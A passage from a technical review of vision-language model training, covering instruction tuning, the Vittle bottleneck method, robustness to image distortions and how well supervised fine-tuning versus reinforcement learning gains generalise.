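*Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh et al., 2025) describes the standard recipe, which comes from the LLaVA models. Developers first train only the connector, on 558,000 image-text pairs, so that its output becomes usable input for the language model. They then train the connector and the language model together on 665,000 instruction examples. The image encoder stays frozen throughout, so this kind of SFT can't distort its features the way fine-tuning distorts CLIP's.

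The finished model still depends on what the frozen encoder picks up and on expectations the language model formed from text. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) added a preliminary "blind" round of instruction tuning, with the images withheld, and found that ordinary tuning worked better after it. The paper attributes the benefit more to shortcuts through the model's existing knowledge than to better vision. A model that has learned to guess likely answers will do well on typical pictures but badly on unusual ones.

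### A limit on how much a model can lose

Oh and colleagues, who tested LLaVA models on translated questions, also derived a mathematical limit on the damage from such shifts. They start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a query $X$, consisting of a picture and a question, and an answer $Y$, it is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

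where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a model gives the same mix of answers to every query, the mutual information is zero. Raw values are hard to compare across subjects, because answers in a narrow field such as medicine vary less to begin with. Effective mutual information (EMI) therefore subtracts the value for the correct answers:

$$\mathrm{EMI}(P) = I_P(X; Y_\theta) - I_P(X; Y)$$

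Here $P$ is the distribution of the data, $Y_\theta$ the model's answer and $Y$ the correct one. Suppose that the test data follow another distribution, $Q$, in which the mix of pictures and the mix of questions have changed, but the relation between the two and the correct answer to any given query have not. Then

$$\mathrm{EMI}(P) - \mathrm{EMI}(Q) \;\le\; \hat H\Big(\sqrt{D(P_{\mathrm{image}}, Q_{\mathrm{image}})} + \sqrt{D(P_{\mathrm{text}}, Q_{\mathrm{text}})}\Big) + 8\,(\delta_P + \delta_Q)^{1/4}$$

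$D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The first square root measures the shift in images and the second the shift in text. The last term concerns the answers, with $\delta_P$ and $\delta_Q$ limiting how far the model's overall mix of answers departs from the correct mix on each dataset. The factor $\hat H$ is the largest combined uncertainty, over all queries, of the correct answer and the model's answer. A more general version adds terms for changes in how questions are paired with images and in the correct answer to the same query.

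The limit is loose. Because of the fourth root, even $\delta_P + \delta_Q = 0.0001$ adds 0.8 to it, whereas the same group later estimated an average loss of 0.026 for LLaVA-1.5 over 27 altered versions of one test. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking shifts by severity than for predicting the size of a loss.

Oh and colleagues checked the ranking on four LLaVA models and 61 shifts. The correlation between the estimated loss and the estimated limit was 0.75 for artificial shifts, such as blur and typing errors, and 0.57 for natural ones, which combined unusual pictures with translated questions. The limit thus accounts for a little over half of the variation in loss under artificial shifts and about a third under natural ones. EMI's rank correlation with the win rate, the share of a model's answers that a GPT-4 judge prefers to reference answers, was between 0.65 and 0.79 for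 artificial shifts and between 0.46 and 0.72 for natural ones.

### Vittle, a bottleneck inside the language model

Nobody can choose the pictures and questions that users will send, but training can change how the model represents them. Oh and colleagues later restated the limit in terms of the model's internal vectors, $Z$, and designed Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning (Vittle) to bring the vectors of familiar and unfamiliar inputs closer together. The aim is to discard details that don't help to predict the answer, such as a picture's brightness or a typing error in the question. In symbols, training should maximise

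$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

These quantities are too hard to compute for a large model, so Vittle minimises a substitute:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log q(y \mid \hat z) + \beta\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\tilde z_v \mid x_v)\,\|\,r_v\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\tilde z_t \mid x_v, x_t)\,\|\,r_t\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the ordinary SFT loss, and the subscripts $v$ and $t$ stand for image and text. The bottleneck sits after layer 24 of the language model's 32. There, two small networks, one for image tokens and one for text tokens, turn each token's vector $z$ into the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the model draws a noisy substitute $\tilde z$ from it. The penalty grows as this distribution departs from a reference distribution $r$ with mean 0 and variance 1. A detail of the input can reach $\tilde z$ only by shifting the mean or reducing the noise, and both raise the penalty.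 Training therefore favours details that improve the answer enough to offset the penalty.

The remaining layers receive $\hat z$, which by the end of training is the average of $z$ and $\tilde z$. Half of the original signal bypasses the bottleneck, so the bottleneck discards information only partially. Training failed to converge when Oh and colleagues gave $\tilde z$ a weight of 0.75 or more, or placed the bottleneck at layer 20 or earlier.

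Vittle was tested on 45 datasets, 30 of which measure performance under distribution shift. Those 30 are 27 altered versions of LB-COCO (90 open-ended questions about ordinary photographs) and three collections of unusual queries from real users. Vittle was also tested on altered images from POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture. Its settings were chosen using only unaltered data. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. The LB-COCO scores are GPT-4o's ratings relative to a reference answer.

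| Test | Standard tuning | Vittle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, unaltered | 87.0 | 87.8 | +0.8 |
| POPE, altered images | 84.1 | 85.0 | +0.9 |
| LB-COCO, unaltered | 77.8 | 76.1 | −1.7 |
| LB-COCO, altered images | 73.4 | 74.2 | +0.8 |
| LB-COCO, altered questions | 72.2 | 74.1 | +1.9 |
| LB-COCO, both altered | 62.3 | 64.4 | +2.1 |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 50.9 | 50.9 | 0.0 |

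On POPE, Vittle slightly improved the model's scores on both original and altered images, but altering the images still lowered the score by almost the same amount as before. On LB-COCO, Vittle made the model more robust but lowered its score on original inputs. When both picture and question were altered, the drop from the original score shrank from 15.5 points to 11.7, although 1.7 points of that reduction came from the lower original score.

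A variant of Vittle that learns the reference distribution did better on the users' queries, raising the score on one collection from 51.6 to 54.6. Results also depended on the model. When both the image and the text were altered, Vittle raised the score of Prism-7B, which has two image encoders, from 53.8 to 63.2. On a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, the average gains on altered LB-COCO were one point or less. Differences that small on 90 questions are weak evidence, even if most are in the same direction.

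Training fewer weights did not by itself help. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the language model and trains a small set of added weights, scored 39.7 when both the image and the question were altered, compared with 62.3 for standard tuning.

### Which distortions hurt current models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models newer than LLaVA-1.5, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It altered images in 49 ways, most at three levels of severity, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine models that answer directly, without written reasoning. On unaltered images from MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, these models scored between 85% and 91%. The table shows how far their scores fell, on average, when the images were altered.

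| Distortion | Points lost on MMBench |
|---|---|
| Sixfold enlargement by interpolation | 30.7 |
| Strong elastic warping | 25.3 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 |
| Mild glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels | 8.1 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 3.2 |

In about 80% of the combinations of model and mild distortion, the score fell by no more than one point. Even heavy JPEG compression lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by an average of only 0.3 points. How bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how much a model's score will drop. Glass blur, for example, lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by 7.0 points at its mildest setting and 4.1 at its strongest.

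Saxena and colleagues suspect that the encoders are the cause. Encoders cut an image into patches. Warping or resampling disturbs the arrangement of pixels within each patch, while darkening or compression largely preserves it. They did not test this explanation. The figures for flips and inversion also need careful interpretation, because the expected answers stayed the same. When asked which object is on the left, for example, a model that correctly interprets a mirrored picture will be marked wrong.

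Scores fell less on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level knowledge, where the worst distortion lowered them by 5.6 to 14.5 points, depending on the model. This was because the models relied less on the pictures. Removing the pictures altogether lowered scores by an average of 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 46.7 on MMBench.

Larger models were not consistently more robust. On MMBench, average score drops tended to shrink with size within each family, but the worst single drop was 26.3 points for the smallest Qwen3-VL model and 29.4 for the largest. On MMMU-Pro, the larger Qwen3-VL models had bigger drops. These trends are tentative because each family had only two or three models. Versions that reason at length before answering were also vulnerable, with worst drops of about 30 points on MMBench.

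Since all 11 models are recent, the benchmark can't show whether newer generations are more robust than older ones. One comparison suggests they can be. Wang, Wang and Cai (2025), in *Cure or Poison?*, wrote POPE's questions into the pictures instead of supplying them as text. The scores of two older models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, fell from about 84% to near chance, while Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 80.2% to 84.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the older models' CLIP encoders attending too much to the written words, but the models also differ in their language models and training data.

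### Where the failures arise

In many failures, the image encoder captures visual information that the model's answer doesn't reflect. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines 83 examples on which Qwen3-VL's answers barely changed when the picture was altered. For each of six VLMs, a simple classifier using the encoder's output could distinguish altered from unaltered pictures with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' answers changed in only 2% to 11% of cases.

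Detecting that a picture has changed is easier than identifying the property that a question asks about. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tests whether models can identify such a property in pictures that contradict what language would lead one to expect, such as a normally yellow object shown in blue. In ten VLMs, the internal vectors encoded the true colour about equally well whether the model answered correctly or not. The errors arose later, when the expected answer outweighed the visible one. These experiments place the fault on the language side, but they examine only finished models, so they can't show whether text pre-training or instruction tuning caused it.

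The connector matters less. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four VLMs the same image encoder and trained a new connector for each on clean images. They then trained the connectors further on both clean and corrupted images, keeping everything else frozen. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, from 58.99% to 59.74%.

Zhu and colleagues also added a module meant to restore corrupted features before they reached the connector. With this module in place, further training of the connector helped in 33 of 36 combinations of model and test. LLaVA-1.5 gained 0.85 points on GQA, but further training on clean images alone produced a gain of 0.53 points, so most of the benefit had little to do with corruption. Without further training of the connector, the module lowered GQA accuracy for three of the four models and raised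 it for the fourth. This is weak evidence against restoring features, because the module had not brought the GQA features closer to their clean versions.

### What fine-tuning itself changes

Showing that SFT caused a weakness requires comparing the same model before and after training. This is difficult for visual instruction tuning because the original language model could not process images. It could follow written instructions, however, and *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability declined after tuning on commonly used datasets. Models whose training examples specified the output format followed instructions more accurately, so at least part of the decline depends on the data.

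The best available comparison for images starts from a model that can already interpret them. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's PaliGemma-3B on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, and tested it on nine other sets. Six are "near" sets, which resemble VQAv2 and mostly derive from it. The three "far" sets require reading text in images, interpreting poor-quality photographs from users, and drawing on outside knowledge. All the fine-tuning used LoRA. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

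| Test | Starting model | Plain SFT | Weights averaged half and half | FTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 54.4 | 86.3 | 71.4 | 81.8 |
| Rephrased questions | 50.1 | 78.9 | 66.4 | 76.7 |
| Questions written to fool a model | 30.5 | 49.8 | 44.0 | 51.0 |
| Average of the six near sets | 45.7 | 75.1 | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| Average of the three far sets | 20.1 | 37.8 | 33.9 | 42.0 |

Unlike CLIP, the model improved on every shifted set. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning kept the structure and loss of pre-training, which fits FLYP's success with CLIP. The low starting scores probably also matter. The scoring compares a model's answer with short answers from ten people, so some of the gain must come from learning to answer in the expected form, which helps on all ten sets.

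Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 32 points on VQAv2, but only part of that gain carried over to the far sets (18 points) and the questions written to fool a model (19 points). It also seems to have made the model more sensitive to unusual questions. Huang and colleagues used the model's internal vectors for the picture, the question and the two combined to measure how far each test example lay from the training data. The correlation between the question's distance and the combined distance rose from 0.34 to 0.48, while the correlation between the picture's distance and the combined distance fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.29.

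Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights lowered every score here, although it works very well for CLIP on ImageNet. This is expected when the starting model is so much weaker. FTP, which limits how far each layer's weights can move during training, was more useful. It scored 4.5 points lower than plain SFT on VQAv2 but 4.2 points higher on the far sets.

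## Does reinforcement learning carry over better than supervised fine-tuning?

SFT improved PaliGemma's accuracy on the far test sets only slightly more than half as much as on the dataset it was trained on. The belief that gains from RL carry over better owes much to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained one VLM, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, with each method on two tasks, then tested it with either the rules or the images changed.

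### The card game and the navigation task

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model sees a picture of four playing cards and must write an equation that equals 24, using each card's value exactly once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. Under the new rule, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every test hand contains at least one of them. To test a change in the pictures rather than the rule, Chu and colleagues trained the model on spades and clubs and tested it on hearts and diamonds.

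The navigation task, V-IRL, uses real street photographs. The model receives written directions that mention landmarks, such as a restaurant at an intersection, and chooses one action at a time. In training it turns by naming a compass direction, such as "northeast". Under the new rule it must name a turn relative to the way it is facing, such as "slightly left". To see how the model handles new pictures, it is tested on 18 routes spread over nine cities around the world, after training only on routes in New York. In both tasks the prompt states the rule that applies.

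Chu and colleagues started from a single checkpoint that had already had some SFT, then either continued with SFT or switched to RL, using about the same amount of computation for each. Their RL algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), on which GRPO builds. A verifier program checks each answer, assigns a reward and reports what was wrong. The model can then try again with its earlier attempts and the verifier's comments in the prompt, up to five times in the card game and twice in navigation. A correct equation earns 5 points, an equation that follows the rules but doesn't equal 24 loses 1, and most other errors lose 2 or 3.

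The table gives results in per cent for hands solved in the card game, single steps in navigation under the new rule, and whole routes in new cities.

| Test | Shared checkpoint | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, new rule | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| V-IRL, new rule | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| GeneralPoints, new suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| V-IRL, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

In all four tests, RL improved on the shared checkpoint and more SFT made it worse. The pattern was the same when text-only versions of the tasks used new rules.

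Some of these differences are small. The percentages for new cities are based on 18 routes. The model completed 3 at the start, 14 after RL and 2 after more SFT, so RL's gain is large but SFT's loss is a single route. Under the new card rule, RL raised the share of hands solved by three percentage points, but six in seven were still unsolved. Under the new navigation rule, the model completed no more than 1% of whole routes after either method.

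SFT's fall to 2.5% may also come from a single repeated error, naming compass directions. Chu and colleagues' example routes begin with a turn, and an episode ends when the model runs out of attempts. A model that kept making this error would fail at the first step of such a route, even if it could follow the rest.

### How much the experiment can support

The visual card game is a poor test of whether SFT's gains carry over, because SFT produced hardly any gain. Its success rate on the training rule never rose clearly above 30%, even in ten further runs with different learning rates and different parts of the model frozen. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT fitted the many reasoning tokens and neglected the few that name the cards.

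"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" also found that RL improved the model's recognition of the cards while SFT made it worse, and it describes the improvement as a by-product of RL's better generalisation. But the reward deducts 1.5 points when the model misreads the cards or misses a landmark in navigation, so RL trained recognition directly. The result shows that RL can improve recognition when the reward penalises recognition errors, but not that rewarding only the final answer would do so.

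RL's success also depended on the starting checkpoint. When Chu and colleagues applied it to the original Llama model in the text-only card game, every run failed because the model's responses rambled too much for the verifier to extract an answer. RL also failed when it started from a checkpoint with so much SFT that the model kept following the old navigation rule and got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new one.

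In the text-only card game, RL also raised accuracy under the new rule more when the model had more attempts. For the same amount of computation, the gain was 0.48 points with one attempt, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five, and 5.99 with ten. RL with several attempts gave the model practice at using the verifier's comments, which ordinary SFT on correct answers did not. To check whether this difference explained SFT's failure, Chu and colleagues also ran SFT on transcripts that included mistakes and the verifier's replies, but accuracy under the new rule still fell.

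Chu and colleagues concluded that memorisation is inherent in SFT rather than a result of the data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. If the rule in the prompt is the same in every training example, a model can ignore it without doing worse in training. When Lin and Zhang varied the instructions during SFT, the model followed instructions it had not seen before and did no worse on familiar ones. Adding a chain of thought to the training answers helped with harder problems, such as hands of five cards or larger grids in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL. Their tasks contained no pictures, so the result applies to Chu and colleagues' tests with new rules but not to their visual tests with new suits and cities.

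How well SFT generalises also depends on the starting model. *VisGym* (2026) gave two VLMs identical SFT on visual puzzles and tested them on harder versions. The newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, generalised better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A result from Llama-3.2-Vision may therefore overstate how badly SFT generalises in current models.

### When SFT does better

*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) compared SFT and RL on four Qwen models of different strength. The training questions came from 13 datasets covering geometry, charts, science diagrams and similar material. SFT used about 50,000 worked solutions written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and RL used about 30,000 questions from the same sources.

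The two RL algorithms tested were GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for moving away from a reference model and skips any question on which the model's sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on four visual mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then GRPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
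| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 34.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 50.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 55.2 | 55.9 |

SFT beat GRPO by about two points on the three weaker models, and GRPO narrowly beat SFT on the strongest. Yu and colleagues explain this by the way GRPO scores answers. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the advantage

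$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that a model writes eight answers and one is correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Weak models get many such questions, whereas SFT gives them a correct solution every time.

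The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that SFT had an advantage on the smaller models because they were learning from stronger ones. The SFT solutions came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family, while RL gave the smaller models no such help. SFT's advantage disappeared for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was itself one of the two teachers.

The amount of data also affected the ranking. With 1,000 to 5,000 examples, SFT was ahead on every model, and SFT on 2,000 examples did about as well as GRPO on 20,000. Between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, GRPO kept improving, while SFT levelled off or declined slightly. This comparison measures data by the number of questions and doesn't account for cost or for how much information each example contains. Each SFT example includes a full worked solution, while each GRPO example includes only the final answer to check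 against.

The results above come from mathematical tests that resemble the training data. Yu and colleagues measured transfer with five general visual tests, on which neither SFT nor RL was consistently better. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the average score rose from 64.5% to 66.4% with SFT and 65.3% with GRPO. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell from 69.3% to 67.4% with SFT, 67.1% with GRPO and 65.8% with DAPO, the method that had improved this model most in mathematics. SFT tended to do better on open-ended questions, and RL on questions with fixed options. SFT also did slightly better than GRPO on questions without pictures.

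Yu and colleagues attribute how well SFT did to its training answers, which came from models in the same family as the trained model and so were worded much like its own output. When the researchers used solutions from a mixture of other sources, SFT lowered scores on general tests more than it had with the same-family answers.

When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, an RL method, on 5,000 or 10,000 questions, the reward kept rising, but accuracy on the mathematical tests rose at first and then fell. A round of SFT beforehand reduced this effect. A rising reward, like a falling SFT loss, is therefore not a reliable sign of better performance on new questions. Yu and colleagues note that they studied only Qwen models and mathematical training, so their rankings may not hold for other tasks.

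### Direct comparisons from 2026

Several later experiments favour RL more clearly. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (Jing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports one of them. It introduces ConVBench, which pairs each of 686 images with two questions whose answers must agree. For example, one question might ask whether a batter has hit the ball, and the other whether the ball is flying towards or away from the batter. A model scores on an image only if it answers both correctly.

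Jing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on similar pairs of questions and answers that GPT-4.1 wrote for 5,000 photographs. They used SFT alone, GRPO alone, and SFT followed by GRPO. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.5 if the answers to the two questions agreed. They measured OOD performance on V\*Bench, a set of 191 questions that require visual search.

*Metric-Bench* (2026) made the same three-way comparison with Qwen3-VL-8B, which it trained to estimate sizes, positions and distances in photographs of rooms. It tested transfer on benchmarks including V\*Bench, RoboSpatial (spatial reasoning) and BLINK (visual perception). The table shows both sets of results in per cent.

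| Starting model and test | Before training | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ConVBench (ID) | 33.2 | 67.0 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, V\*Bench | 64.4 | 57.7 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, V\*Bench | 61.8 | 63.4 | 68.6 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, RoboSpatial | 53.1 | 40.9 | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, BLINK | 58.6 | 51.3 | 81.8 | 34.5 |

In Jing and colleagues' experiment, GRPO came within three points of SFT on ConVBench but scored 22.5 points higher than SFT on V\*Bench and 15.8 points higher than the starting model. V\*Bench has 191 questions, so GRPO answered about 43 more correctly than SFT, far too many to be chance. SFT answered about 13 fewer correctly than the starting model, but that difference is less certain.

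RL training included a reward for consistency that had no counterpart in SFT, but this can't easily explain the whole difference in performance. When Jing and colleagues reduced the weight of the consistency reward from 0.5 to 0.3, the model still scored 76.3% on V\*Bench, and when they removed the accuracy reward instead, it scored 75.5%. However, they did not report a run without the consistency reward, which would have been the closest match to SFT.

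The results from *Metric-Bench* are harder to interpret. Its SFT data contained reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5, a model from another family, and Yu and colleagues found this kind of data the most harmful. The paper also doesn't report the SFT model's score on the training task, so SFT may have failed to learn that task. Versions of one model, all trained to measure rooms, score between 34.5% and 81.8% on BLINK. This range seems more likely to come from differences in how the versions format their answers than from such large changes in perception.

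*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons of this kind measure whether training damages existing abilities, rather than whether new ones generalise. On RoboSpatial, RL scored only two points above the starting model while SFT scored twelve points below it, so most of RL's lead comes from avoiding damage. On V\*Bench, by contrast, most of the gap that Jing and colleagues found is RL's gain over the starting model.

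Other comparisons point the same way. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) trained a video-generating model on visual reasoning tasks with SFT and with two forms of RL, using the same data and starting model. On unfamiliar tasks, SFT scored 0.328 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the two forms of RL scored 0.345 and 0.377. *Robo3D-VLM* (2026) reports that RL beat SFT on the same data on all 13 of its measures of spatial understanding. In robot control, OOD success rates were about 75% for RL and 55% for SFT, results that *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) closely reproduced.

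### The same questions are not the same amount of training

Even when SFT and RL use the same questions, RL usually trains on far more text. For example, Jing and colleagues' GRPO sampled eight answers to every question, whereas a typical SFT dataset has one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, using Qwen models without images. When they matched the number of correct answers each method learned from, SFT generalised much better than before. When they gave both methods the same total budget of sampled answers, SFT generalised as well as RL. When they also mixed data sources carefully, SFT generalised better than RL.

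No experiment described here repeats that comparison with images. Lu and colleagues found that SFT on examples chosen for their difficulty beat RL on OOD images, which is some evidence that the result would be similar. The usual comparison, with one supplied answer per question, still helps someone with a fixed dataset choose a method. But it can't show that RL's loss function makes the gains carry over, because the amount and variety of the training text also differ.

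### Rewards whose gains do not carry over

RL's gains can be limited to the training task. Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, trained VLMs to locate buttons and other items in screenshots. The model can request an enlarged crop of the image before it answers. They wanted to know whether learning to zoom in would also help with photographs and charts. They froze the image encoder and connector throughout, began with SFT on successful examples from a larger model, then compared several rewards for RL. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in per cent. ScreenSpot-Pro consists of screenshots, and PerceptionBench tests perception on other kinds of image.

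| Training | ScreenSpot-Pro | PerceptionBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 78.6 | 42.1 |
| SFT, then RL that rewards a correct final answer and format | 79.2 | 40.9 |
| SFT, then RL that also rewards useful crops and coherent reasoning | 80.4 | 45.1 |

With the simplest reward, RL slightly improved accuracy on screenshots but not on other images. Accuracy on PerceptionBench, which has 3,000 questions, fell by 1.2 points. That fall could be partly chance, but there was clearly no gain comparable to the one on screenshots. A fuller reward improved both scores. It gives credit for crops that overlap the target, with a bonus for finding small targets, and uses a second model to judge the written reasoning. On the newer Qwen3.8-27B, the same recipe raised PerceptionBench accuracy from 52.6% after SFT to 59.7%.

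SFT on screenshots had already improved results on other images before RL was applied. It raised the PerceptionBench score from 38.6% to 42.1% for the first model and from 46.6% to 52.6% for the second. However, SFT lowered the second model's score on questions about hallucination from 41.0% to 33.2%, and RL then raised it to 43.9%. Because RL was applied after SFT, these figures show what RL adds but not how it would compare with an equal amount of further SFT.

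RL also helps less as the test data gets further from the training data. In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on one medical task at a time and tested each resulting model on other tasks. A model trained on one view of abdominal organs often improved on other views of them. It improved less on images of pneumonia, and hardly at all on microscope slides or retinal scans.

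Jeddi and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 16 sampled answers was correct. RL mostly made the model more likely to give on its first try a correct answer that it could already produce within 16 tries. On the more distant tasks, RL sometimes reduced the chance that any of the 16 was correct, especially when the model had no prior medical SFT. A VLM that other researchers had trained with extensive medical SFT improved on both measures, but its training used far more medical data than these RL runs did.

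### Whether to use SFT before RL

Since each method has strengths, developers commonly use SFT first and RL second. The experiments above show mixed results for this sequence. Starting with SFT was essential for Chu and colleagues' Llama model. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, it raised RL's scores by 3.3 to 7.0 points on the weakest model and changed them by −0.1 to 1.0 points on the strongest. In Jing and colleagues' experiment, it gave the best score on ConVBench but lowered the V\*Bench score by four points compared with RL alone. In *Metric-Bench*, it lowered every transfer score.

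These results are consistent if SFT mainly helps by making a model capable of earning rewards. A model that already answers in the right format and is sometimes correct needs SFT less, and may lose other abilities from it. In image captioning, *S-GRPO* (2026) found that plain GRPO stalled when it started from the base model, while full SFT achieved the best captioning score but severely damaged general abilities. Its method adds the reference answer to the group of sampled answers so that there is always an answer to reward. This scored 1.011 on a measure of similarity to human captions, close to SFT's 1.017, without the same damage to general abilities.

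The amount of SFT probably matters more than whether there is any. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which early SFT checkpoints were better starting points for RL than later ones. This agrees with Chu and colleagues' failure to rescue an over-trained model with RL. The survey also cites evidence that some methods had seemed to beat SFT followed by RL because of bugs in the training software. Once researchers fixed the bugs, SFT followed by RL did best.

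## What explains the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why RL's gains often carry over better than SFT's. RL may learn mostly from examples of medium difficulty, stay closer to the starting model, improve the image encoder, or explore a wider range of answers. SFT on the right examples should do as well as RL if RL's advantage comes from the examples it learns from, but not if the advantage comes from training on rewards as such.

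### Examples of medium difficulty

When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, GRPO's advantages reduce to

$$\hat A_{\mathrm{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}} \qquad\qquad \hat A_{\mathrm{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero.

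Lu and colleagues argue that this acts as a filter. GRPO skips examples that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, while SFT trains on every example. To test the idea, they sampled eight answers to each training example and called the example easy if all eight were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equal numbers of each kind for 100 steps. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

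| Examples used for SFT | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.26 | 57.32 | 41.13 |
| Easy | 79.22 | 59.37 | 42.16 |
| Medium | 85.52 | 58.67 | 42.49 |
| Hard | 85.34 | 43.25 | 34.93 |

Medium and hard examples raised ImageNet accuracy about equally, but only the hard ones lowered accuracy on the shifted sets. Answers had to match ImageNet's label exactly to count as correct, so the model may have recognised some hard images but called them something else. The harm was much smaller in visual grounding, where the model must draw a box around a described object. There, hard examples changed accuracy on two shifted sets by +0.4 and −1.0 points.

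The main experiment compared GRPO with SFT when trained on all examples, only medium-difficulty examples, and all but the hard examples. Each run used LoRA and lasted 600 steps. GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt. In the table, RefCOCO is the in-distribution test for grounding, and Ref-L4 and Lisa are the out-of-distribution tests.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | RefCOCO | Ref-L4 | Lisa | Average of the four shifted sets |
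|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 | 85.0 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 59.1 |
| SFT, all examples | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 90.0 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 57.6 |
| GRPO | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 89.9 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT, medium only | 92.2 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 90.2 | 73.2 | 70.1 | 60.4 |
| SFT, easy and medium | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 61.1 |

Leaving out the hard examples was enough to put SFT ahead of GRPO by an average of 1.6 points under distribution shift. Lu and colleagues report an average of 62.1 for SFT, which would make the lead 2.6 points, but the four scores they list average 61.1. GRPO's accuracy on ImageNet-R dropped sharply partway through training, so a lead of this size may depend on when training stops.

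None of the methods changed the starting model's average much. Ordinary SFT lowered it by 1.5 points, GRPO raised it by 0.4, and SFT without hard examples raised it by 2.0. On ImageNet-R, every method did worse than the starting model.

Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the full training set. Adding them back until they made up 5% lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.7 points. They also produced larger gradients than the other examples, which helps explain why a small share of them reduced accuracy this much.

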